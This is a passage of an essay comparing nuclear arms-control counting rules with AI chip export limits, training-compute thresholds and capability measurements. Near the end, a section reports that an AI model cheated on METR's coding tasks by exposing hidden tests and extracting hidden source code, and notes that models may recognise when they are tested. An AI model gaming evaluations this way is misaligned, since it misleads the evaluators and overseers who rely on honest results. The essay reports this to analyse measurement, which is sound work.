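|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine missiles | 400 | 8 | 3,200 | 8 | 3,200 |
| Land-based missiles | 500 | 3 | 1,500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| Bombers with ALCMs | 120 | 10 | 1,200 | 20 | 2,400 |
| Other bombers | 100 | 1 | 100 | 16 | 1,600 |
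| Total | 1,120 | | 6,000 | | 8,700 |

The force counts as exactly 6,000 warheads but can carry 45 per cent more. Analysts expected the real arsenals to show a similar gap. Under the treaty's counting rules, the United States had 10,563 warheads in September 1990 and the Soviet Union 10,271, so a limit of 6,000 meant cuts of 43 and 42 per cent. Independent estimates put the actual reduction at about a third, from a combined 23,300 strategic warheads to about 16,000.

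The rules also affected which bombers were worth buying. One bomber with ALCMs counted as ten warheads toward the limit and carried 20 weapons, while ten bombers without ALCMs also counted as ten warheads but carried 160 weapons. In theory, the owner of the force above could have replaced all its bombers with 700 that had no ALCMs. These would have counted as 700 warheads and carried 11,200 weapons, although no government would have paid for them.

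### Why bombers counted for less

The Soviet Union did not want this discount at first. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* records that its 1985 proposal would have counted the bombs and short-range missiles on American bombers towards a ceiling of 6,000 "nuclear charges". Rowny, the general who had opposed SALT II, recalls suggesting to Soviet officials that all the ALCMs on a bomber should count as one warhead, and says the idea came up again at the October 1986 Reykjavik summit. The United States got the figure of one for bombers without ALCMs, and the two sides compromised on ten and eight for bombers with them.

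As with SALT II's generous treatment of cruise missiles, the strategic argument for the discount is that bombers are too slow for a surprise attack on silos and, unlike missiles, can be called back. Counting bombers at a discount encourages countries to move warheads from the more dangerous weapon to the less dangerous one.

Critics mostly accepted that bombers were less dangerous but objected to the size of the discount. In *START II*, a study for the US Department of Energy, Gaines (1991) called this discount the "bomber loophole" and thought more realistic counting would weaken the incentive to build the B-2 stealth bomber. As the talks neared their end, The Washington Post reported that the undercounting left room for planned American production of 1,633 new short-range missiles and at least 1,200 advanced cruise missiles, as well as thousands of bombs.

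The strategic argument justifies some discount, but it seems too weak to justify counting 16 weapons as one. It is also weaker for stealth bombers and low-flying cruise missiles, because a slow weapon that radar cannot detect may arrive without warning. The end of the Cold War, not the treaty, prevented the build-up that the critics feared. Bush cancelled the new short-range missile in September 1991, and the United States built only 21 B-2s.

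### Taking warheads off missiles

*Downloading* means removing warheads from deployed missiles so that each missile counts for less. It lets a country meet a limit while keeping its missiles and silos in service. This also makes breakout easier, because the country can *upload* the missiles by putting the warheads back, which takes far less time than building new ones.

START I therefore limited downloading to 1,250 warheads per side at any one time. Apart from one special case on each side, a state could download only two types of missile, by at most four warheads per missile and 500 in total. It could not download heavy missiles, probably because an SS-18 with only a few warheads would have had the most room to put others back.

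The Soviet special case was the SS-N-18, a submarine missile that the two governments agreed in 1987 to count as seven warheads. In late 1990 Soviet officials said that they had cut every SS-N-18 to three warheads and destroyed the parts designed to hold seven. The treaty counted each missile as three warheads but deducted the other four from the Soviet downloading allowance of 1,250. The Soviet Union had 224 of these missiles, so the deductions came to 896 warheads and left 354 for other types.

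A state that removed more than two warheads from a missile also had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a smaller one. This should have made uploading, or putting warheads back, slow, but the negotiators never defined the platform, and each side could decide for itself what to destroy. According to the American commentary, nobody would check. Gaines concluded that inspectors could detect uploading but not prevent it.

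Unlike the SALT agreements, START I let each side send inspectors to the other's bases, where they could choose a missile and check that it carried no more warheads than the number attributed to it.

START II, which Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have relied much more on downloading. It would have set a ceiling of 3,500 warheads and banned land-based missiles carrying more than one. According to FAS, Russia could have kept 105 of its 170 SS-19s by downloading them, and the United States could have met its obligations cheaply by downloading Trident and Minuteman III missiles. *Senate Executive Report 104-10* notes that the treaty would also have counted all the warheads deployed on bombers. START II never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002, the day after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences.

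### The RS-24

On 29 May 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, a mobile missile with several warheads. Russia already had a similar mobile missile, the Topol-M (SS-27 to the Americans), which START I counted as carrying one warhead. American critics said that the RS-24 was a Topol-M with a new front end. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* (2010), written by a group of critics of Russian and American arms control policy, refers to the SS-27 "including the MIRVed version", meaning the version with several warheads.

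Article V of START I banned testing a missile with more warheads than the number attributed to its type, and banned raising that number for both existing and new types. If the RS-24 was a Topol-M, the 2007 test broke the treaty, and Russia could not have made it legal by declaring a higher number. If the RS-24 was a new type, as Russia treated it, the treaty allowed the missile and would have counted it at the largest number of warheads tested.

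In the 1980s the Soviet Union claimed that its SS-25 was an old missile, because SALT II allowed only one new type. START I allowed new types but not extra warheads on existing ones, so Russia had an incentive to claim that an existing missile was new.

The treaty's test for a new type was looser than SALT II's. A missile was new if it differed in its number of stages or type of fuel, by at least 10 per cent in launch weight or length, or by at least 5 per cent in the diameter of its first stage. An increase of at least 21 per cent in throw-weight also made it new if the length of the first stage changed by at least 5 per cent. The RS-24 and the Topol-M both have three solid-fuel stages and look nearly the same size, and the United States calls the RS-24 the SS-27 Mod 2, classing it as a variant of the Topol-M. But photographs and press reports are not precise enough to settle whether two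 missiles differ by 5 or 10 per cent, so the critics' suspicion was reasonable but unproven in public.

The dispute made almost no difference to the total, because Russia was far below 6,000 warheads by then, but it mattered more as a precedent. The ban on raising the number of warheads counted for a missile was meant to stop a state from deploying many missiles that each counted as one warhead and then adding warheads to all of them. If a state could rename the missile whenever it added warheads, the ban would not constrain it. START I expired on 5 December 2009, and Russia put its first RS-24s into service soon afterwards.

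### Counting real warheads

George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the much shorter Moscow Treaty in 2002, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. It had no counting rules, so each government chose its own. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) explains that the United States counted the weapons stored at its bomber bases, while Russia did not count its bomber weapons.

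Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START on 8 April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. It set three limits for each side, which both had to meet by February 2018:

| What counted | Limit |
|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed heavy bomber | 1,550 |
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 700 |
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | 800 |

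For missiles, the treaty dropped attribution and counted the warheads on board. Each side declared its totals every six months and, up to ten times a year, could inspect one of the other's bases at short notice. The host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and they picked one missile to check. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

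Ten inspections a year sound like few, but they can deter cheating on a scale that matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state has 500 deployed missiles and secretly adds two warheads to 50 of them, which gives it 100 extra. Each inspection of a missile chosen at random then has a one-in-ten chance of finding a false figure. The chance that at least one of ten inspections does so is

$$1-0.9^{10}=65\%$$

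and over three years it rises to 96 per cent. If the state cheats on only five missiles, the chance in one year is about 10 per cent, but it gains only ten warheads.

New START counted the warheads each missile carried, so nobody needed to decide whether Russia's RS-24 was a new type.

### One warhead per bomber

The treaty did not apply the same principle to bombers. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on bombers from day to day, so inspectors would have found nothing to count. The United States offered to count the weapons stored at bomber bases, but Russia refused inspections of the storage bunkers. The two sides then chose an arbitrary figure of one warhead per bomber.

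Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, called this a "fake" counting rule. In March 2010 he compared the forces of the day as New START would count them with the warheads he estimated each side had available:

| | Counted under New START | Available | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,650 | 2,100 | 450 |
| Russia | 1,740 | 2,600 | 860 |

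He estimated that the 1,310 uncounted warheads were more than Britain, China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan had combined. He wrote that the treaty lowered the limit on deployed warheads but not the number deployed, since it allowed almost as many as the Moscow Treaty did.

The first official figures, in 2011, made the gap between counted and available American warheads look smaller. According to Kristensen's *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, the United States declared 1,800 warheads, about 144 of them counted for bombers. Fewer than half of those bombers had nuclear missions, and the rest counted only because they still had some of the nuclear equipment. Kristensen estimated that American bomber bases held at most 300 weapons, so about 1,950 warheads were available, roughly 150 more than the count. Including aircraft that would never have carried nuclear weapons offset some of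 the undercounting of weapons for the nuclear bombers.

Ford (2010), a former State Department official, calculated in *The "New START" Agreement* how many warheads a small bomber force could carry under the rule. He credited the United States with 44 nuclear B-52s carrying up to 20 weapons each and 16 B-2s carrying up to 16 each. These bombers would count as 60 warheads but could carry 1,136. Even if every American missile at the time had carried just one warhead, the country could have deployed 1,922, which was above the lower end of the Moscow Treaty's range. Ford did not consider this a disaster, but he thought the White House's claim of a one-third reduction was misleading.

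### The argument over New START

The group published by the Heritage Foundation criticized New START more harshly. START I had capped the ALCMs on each bomber at 20 for the United States and 16 for the Soviet Union, and New START had no such cap. New START also dropped START I's bans on launching long-range missiles from aircraft and placing them on ships. The group argued that Russia could put MIRVed missiles on a large aircraft and count the whole load as one warhead, even though slowness had justified the discount and such missiles would not be slow. It also claimed that New START failed to limit missiles on railway cars, because its definition of a mobile launcher required a "self-propelled device".

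The Obama administration answered that a railway launcher would count under the treaty's general definition of a launcher, and the Senate recorded the same understanding when it approved the treaty. As the argument over the SS-19 had shown, an understanding that only one side records does not bind the other. The gap was probably narrower than the critics claimed, and in practice it didn't matter, because Russia dropped its work on a railway missile in 2017 and never deployed long-range ballistic missiles on aircraft.

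Defenders of the treaty also had a good reply on bombers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) pointed out that if "deployed" means loaded and ready, bombers have no deployed warheads and the treaty overcounts them. The treaty undercounts them only if weapons stored at the base count as deployed. The Center added that satellites could still track the number of Russian bombers, and that the United States had more nuclear bombers than Russia, so any advantage was American. It quoted Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, who noted that Washington had sought preferential treatment for bombers for some 40 years and that START I had granted it.

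None of this explains why New START counted each bomber as one warhead. Kristensen asked why the negotiators had not chosen ten, as START I did for American bombers with ALCMs, or twelve. Counting each bomber as ten would have needed no inspections either, so Russia's objection to inspections can't be the whole reason.

The 2011 figures suggest another reason for counting so few warheads per bomber. Russia had 76 bombers and 1,461 warheads on its missiles. At ten warheads per bomber, its total would have been 2,221, far above the limit of 1,550, and it would have had to cut its missile force deeply. The United States, with 1,656 warheads on its missiles, would have been even further over. The low figure for bombers let both presidents announce a low total without changing their forces much.

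Under New START, as Kristensen pointed out, a state could also use the warheads it saved through the bomber discount to put more warheads on fast missiles. START I had limited this by allowing no more than 4,900 of the 6,000 warheads on missiles, but New START had a single ceiling for all warheads. The discount could therefore work against its original purpose, since the case for it in 1986 had been that it would shift weapons away from missiles. This criticism was probably the most serious one made of the new rule, and neither the Center nor Pifer answered it.

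Russia may have had another reason to accept the low number. If the treaty had counted the weapons American bombers really carried, the United States would have needed to cut about 400 warheads elsewhere, most easily by removing them from its submarine missiles. That would have left more empty places on those missiles to refill in a crisis.

### Empty places on American missiles

American missiles already had many empty places, while Russia, according to Kristensen, loaded its missiles close to capacity. The United States planned to meet New START with 400 land-based missiles carrying one warhead each, 240 submarine missiles and 60 bombers. That left

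$$1{,}550-400-60=1{,}090$$

warheads for the submarine missiles, an average of about 4.5 each. START I had counted the Trident II missile as eight warheads and the Minuteman III as up to three. Loaded to those figures, the same missiles would carry

$$240\times8+400\times3=3{,}120$$

warheads, and Ford's 60 bombers could add another 1,136. The United States could not fill all these places, because its whole military stockpile is only about 3,700 warheads, and refitting the land-based missiles would take years. But it could roughly double the number on its missiles without building a new one.

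START I's limits on downloading would have restrained this, but New START had no such limits. Instead, its cap of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers was meant to limit breakout by limiting where a state could put extra missiles. The cap did not address empty warhead spaces on missiles already deployed.

### Converted tubes and B-52s

The cap of 800 forced the United States to get rid of launchers, and Russia objected to how it did so. The Navy disabled four tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, 56 in all. The Air Force removed nuclear equipment from 41 B-52s. In February 2018 the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers. The Russian foreign ministry said that it could not confirm that the Americans had made these tubes and aircraft unusable for nuclear weapons. It also objected to four silos that the United States had stopped counting because it used them for training.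 By the Russian count the true figure was

$$800+56+41+4=901$$

START I had very strict rules for removing launchers from the count. Submarine tubes counted until the owner cut the whole missile section out of the hull or removed the tubes and cut them in two, which is why the 96 converted tubes stayed on the American count. The Congressional Research Service describes New START's rules as "far less demanding". A state could, for instance, develop its own method of disabling silos and demonstrate it to the other side, which could not reject the method.

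The United States therefore had the better legal argument, since the treaty allowed conversion and did not require irreversible destruction. But Russia had reason for concern, because if the Navy could reopen the 56 tubes, they could hold missiles with up to 448 warheads, and 41 B-52s could carry another 820 weapons at 20 each. While START I had counted launchers that could never fire again, New START left out launchers that their owner might be able to restore, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure how hard that would be.

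In March 2019 the Russian ambassador in Washington said that Russia would not discuss extending New START until the United States had dealt with the complaint. The complaint was still unresolved on 3 February 2021, when the two governments extended the treaty for five years, the maximum it allowed.

### New weapons outside the count

In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Russia accepted that its new ten-warhead missile and its Avangard glider, which rides on a missile and then manoeuvres towards its target, would count under New START. It argued that some of the others did not count because they did not meet the treaty's definitions of a launcher or heavy bomber.

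That reading of the text was plausible, because New START limited specific kinds of weapon, not everything that could carry a warhead between continents. Either side could raise the issue of new kinds of weapon in the treaty's consultative commission, the successor to the one created under SALT. American officials held technical talks with Russia about them, but the treaty did not require a side to stop work on a new weapon during such talks. If Russia deploys the cruise missile and the drone in large numbers, they will be a category shift like the small warships of the 1930s, and possibly a larger one.

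### Suspension and expiry

The two sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and the State Department declared Russia in breach the following January. On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits. The treaty allowed withdrawal with three months' notice but had no provision for suspension, so the United States called the move invalid. It then stopped sending Russia its data and notifications.

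Russia's last declaration, for 1 September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The last American figure, for 1 March 2023, was 1,419. Without inspections or declarations, the United States became less sure of the Russian number. In January 2025 the State Department told Congress that Russia had probably been close to the limit during 2024 and might at times have slightly exceeded it. From its last declared total, Russia could have exceeded the limit by adding a second warhead to each of two missiles.

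In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after it ended if the United States did the same. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026), the United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. Days later Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

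Neither country can now easily check whether the other is staying within those limits. Satellites still show silos, submarines and bombers, as they did in 1972, but neither country's inspectors have counted the warheads on the other's missiles since 2020.

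## Limits and thresholds for AI, 2022–2026

Since October 2022 governments have also set numerical limits on AI, mostly as rules for companies rather than agreements with each other. Like the treaty negotiators, they had to choose proxies, because nobody can directly measure how much harm an AI model could do. American export rules measure the speed of the chips that developers use. European and American laws count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, that is, to adjust it on examples until it performs well. Researchers have also tried to measure what finished models can do.

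### Chips designed for a limit

Developers train large models on thousands of specialised chips working together, and the American company Nvidia makes most of them. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for selling the most powerful ones to China, and it normally refused. The rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide, lists the first, which was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second was a score of at least 4,800 on a measure that BIS later named *total processing performance* (TPP). TPP multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers,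 so its TPP is

$$989\times16\approx15{,}800$$

Nvidia's older A100 met both conditions narrowly. Within weeks the company offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it also cut the link speed of the H100 and sold the result as the H800. Neither chip lost any speed at the arithmetic used in AI. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could choose to fail the one that mattered less to its customers. Slower links hamper training because the chips must keep exchanging results, but engineers can partly compensate in software. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

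BIS revised the rule in October 2023. It dropped link speed and added *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that buyers could not simply combine many small, fast chips. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, quotes the agency's reason, which was to catch chips below the old limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI". The new rule controlled a data-centre chip if it fell into any of these groups:

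| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 or more |

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, about 1 per cent below the 2,400 threshold. It used the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, with most of the computing parts switched off, so its density was only 2.9. The unused silicon kept the H20 outside the rule, because the same TPP on a chip smaller than 740 square millimetres would have put its density above the 3.2 limit.

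The table uses the commonly published specifications of each chip.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

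Nvidia restored full link speed in the H20 because the rule no longer counted it. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, at about 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. No version of the rule had counted memory speed, which often determines how quickly a trained model can respond to users. Nvidia was therefore building to the limit on arithmetic while shifting capability into memory.

Nvidia sold all three chips lawfully and openly. The H800 gave Chinese developers all of the H100's arithmetic performance, so the 2022 rule achieved little against it. The H20 gave them only 15 per cent, so the 2023 rule did hold back training, even though Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit that rule almost exactly.

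In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip to get around the threshold, she would control it the very next day. The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, this time citing its memory and link speeds, and it relented that summer. In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that BIS set in January 2026, including tests in the United States, checks on buyers, and a cap on shipments to China at half the number that went to American customers.

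By November 2026 Nvidia could sell the H20 and H200 to vetted Chinese companies but not its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. It had stopped shipping the licensed chips without giving a reason, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Beijing was also restricting imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. By then other factors were also holding down sales, perhaps more than the American limit was.

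### Renting instead of buying

An export limit counts chips that cross a border, but a developer only needs access to them. As BIS tightened its rules, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not buy the chips but could apparently rent time on them in data centres there. This was a category shift from owning hardware, which the rule counted, to buying a service, which it did not clearly count.

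In October 2023 BIS banned exports of these chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS and the chips' operators also disagreed about what this covered. BIS now maintains that it always included chips whose computing time an operator sold to Chinese companies. The operators' narrower reading was probably better. A chip that a Malaysian company buys and installs is most naturally "for" that company, and in 2025 BIS had announced that it would not enforce restrictions that would have limited such computing services. BIS has a stronger case where somebody built a data centre for a single Chinese customer.

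Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s. That is low compared with the sales Washington had already approved, as several Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

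The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share their resources and workloads over a network. The law firm Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That may be ordinary compliance, but an operator could also spread Chinese customers over several unlinked sites with fewer than 750 chips each. This would not help much with training a large model, because the chips would have to work together, which would link the sites. It would work better for running many small experiments or a finished model that answers users' questions.

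The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shoppers or viewers see next. These can run on the same chips as language models, so how well the exemption works depends on how much the operator knows about what its customers are running.

Some Chinese developers may simply have broken the rules. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. Even if the finding holds, it doesn't prove smuggling, because such patterns can identify a type of chip but not the country it was in. Models trained on Blackwells rented in Malaysia would show the same patterns.

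### What a training threshold counts

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and lawmakers in California and New York have chosen 10^26. A cluster of 750 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed performs about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, so it would need about 13 months to reach 10^25.

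Crossing these thresholds brings obligations but is not prohibited. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, argues that regulators should use a threshold only to select models for closer scrutiny, and not as the sole basis for deciding how to regulate them. He notes that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and that the companies renting out the chips could confirm the figure without seeing the model.

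The count depends on which operations it includes. In *pre-training*, the model learns general knowledge from a huge body of data. *Post-training* then improves its performance on particular tasks through methods such as *fine-tuning* on selected examples and *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries out answers and training reinforces the good ones. Developers may also use one model to write *synthetic data* for training another.

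*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, notes that there is no agreed standard for counting training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. The EU counts cumulatively and includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. California's SB 53 of September 2025 counts the original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but its definition does not mention synthetic data.

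In a hypothetical example, a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data.

| Method | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Final pre-training run only | 8 × 10^25 |
| Original run and later modifications, as in California | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Cumulative count, as in the EU | 10.5 × 10^25 |

Only the last figure is above 10^26, so a developer who wanted to stay below California's threshold would have reason to argue that computing used to generate synthetic data does not count. If a regulator accepted this argument, the developer could shift more of its computing into generating data.

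Lawmakers also had to decide what happens when one company modifies another's model. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025 treat a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Some modifications that fall below these thresholds still add a good deal of capability.

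None of these definitions counts the failed runs and experiments that teach a developer how to train the final model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. The naval treaties similarly left fuel out of a ship's tonnage. Leaving out this work is reasonable if the aim is to compare finished models, but it lets a rich developer put a great deal of effort into a model without adding to the count.

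### Better models from less compute

Training compute can become a poor measure of capability even when nobody is trying to evade a limit, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but did better on many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why.

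Until 2024 most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September of that year, researchers found ways to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. With these methods a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold and still get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would need only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The same change would cut a model's training compute from 2 × 10^26 FLOP to about 2.2 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold but still above the EU's, without changing its performance.

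Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure is rough and varies with the test, and it had to estimate both models' compute because OpenAI does not publish it. But the direction of the change is fairly well supported. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4 was released, most of the best models used less than three times its compute. Outside estimates usually put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of those models were probably below 10^26.

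OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller for commercial reasons. Its rivals were ahead in coding, and Epoch AI argues that applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time and experimentation. OpenAI was probably not trying to avoid regulation. Trump had revoked the American federal threshold in January 2025, California had not yet passed its law, and a model well above 10^25 FLOP gains nothing under the EU's rule by being somewhat smaller. This drift of the proxy may be temporary, since Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had learnt to apply the new methods at scale.

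A slower kind of drift comes from better algorithms. The law journal article cites research finding that improved methods for training language models are worth a doubling of the compute budget every nine months. On that estimate, the compute needed to match a model that once took 10^26 FLOP falls after *t* months to

$$C(t)=10^{26}\times2^{-t/9}$$

which reaches 10^25 after 30 months. The most advanced developers will mostly use the savings to build stronger models, so their best work may stay above the line. The problem is with those who follow, since they can reach a capability that once required scrutiny with a model too small to receive any. The European Commission can adjust its threshold for this, but if it lowers the number, it will also cover more models that pose little risk.

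Heim's main argument against evasion is that a developer who cuts training compute also cuts capability. He limits this claim to a given architecture and algorithm, where it is convincing, but a developer can change the method. In the law-firm article *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes one such change, *distillation*, in which a large "teacher" model trains a smaller "student". A company could train a teacher with more than 10^25 FLOP and never offer it in Europe, then use it to train a student with less than 10^25 FLOP and sell the student there, even though the student might be nearly as capable.

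Europe's cumulative count would include the compute the teacher used to generate training data, but it is less clear whether it should include the compute used to train the teacher. Harned adds that regulators can also classify a model as high-impact on other evidence, so using distillation to stay under the threshold might fail. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million.

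There is no well-documented case of a developer keeping a model below a compute threshold to escape a law. Such a case would be hard to spot, because developers now rarely publish their compute figures and may choose a smaller model because it is cheaper to run. The incentive has also been weak, since the duties above the threshold are mostly testing and reporting, and the largest developers already do much of both.

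### Three readings of one model

Compute is a proxy for capability, so it would seem better to measure capability itself. METR, an American non-profit organisation, does this with a *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Its testers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June 2026 METR (2026) published three results from the same tests:

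| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As success | More than 270 | Not given |

METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibited. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

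The measured horizon depends heavily on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts ten of the longest tasks, solves four, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 67 per cent if the tester excludes the four cheating attempts. At 40 per cent, the model's horizon is shorter than these tasks. At 67 or 80 per cent, it is longer than any task in the test, so the tester has to extend the curve beyond the data. That is why the upper end of one of METR's intervals is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

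Counting cheating as failure may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR learns most from. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

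METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, though METR did not change its conclusions as a result. The post therefore gives readers less assurance than a fully independent test would, but more than a developer's own announcement.

No law limited the time horizon, so OpenAI had no limit to evade. METR instead found that the measure had drifted, because finishing a task became weaker evidence of the skill being tested once the model found other ways to finish it. If an agreement required a halt at a time horizon of 40 hours, the choice of scoring method would decide whether this model had reached it. The usual method would also favour a developer whose model cheats, because every detected attempt lowers the score. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, so their results may not show how they behave in ordinary use.

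### An index that Anthropic's models rate

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a different kind of measurement in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. It uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the two levels most relevant here. At AL3, AI performs large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

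In August, Anthropic rated 26 per cent of its research and development work at AL4, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It rated more than 90 per cent at AL3 or above and none at AL5. It used its own models to make these ratings from internal records, including Slack messages.

The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is a matter of judgement, and most of the work lies close to it. If 90 per cent is at AL3 or above and 26 per cent is at AL4, 64 per cent is at AL3. A slightly more generous rater that moved one in five of those cases up to AL4 would raise the AL4 share from 26 to 39 per cent. The evidence is stronger for the rise since February than for the share itself, because a consistent bias would affect both months. But part of the rise could come from a change in how Anthropic's staff and models write about their work.

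Anthropic had earlier tried to measure the same thing with a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in May 2026 and found that it gave little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions. Work records avoid some of those problems, but nobody outside the company can check them yet.

The published index shows no evasion, since no rule depends on it. Anthropic declares the figure about itself, as governments declared the weight of their own battleships in 1937, except that outsiders could photograph a battleship. At present a high figure may help Anthropic, because it advertises what Claude can do. If an agreement made the index a trigger, Anthropic would gain from a low figure instead.

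Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to its own risk staff's, to monitor these measurements. If the evaluators rated a random sample of the same records by hand, they could estimate how often Anthropic's models choose the wrong level, and whether those levels are too high or too low.

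## What the treaty record implies for indirect signs of AI capability

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers AI far more capable than people too dangerous to build for now, has drafted an example treaty to prevent its development. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP from an international body, which could monitor and pause them. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains these thresholds.

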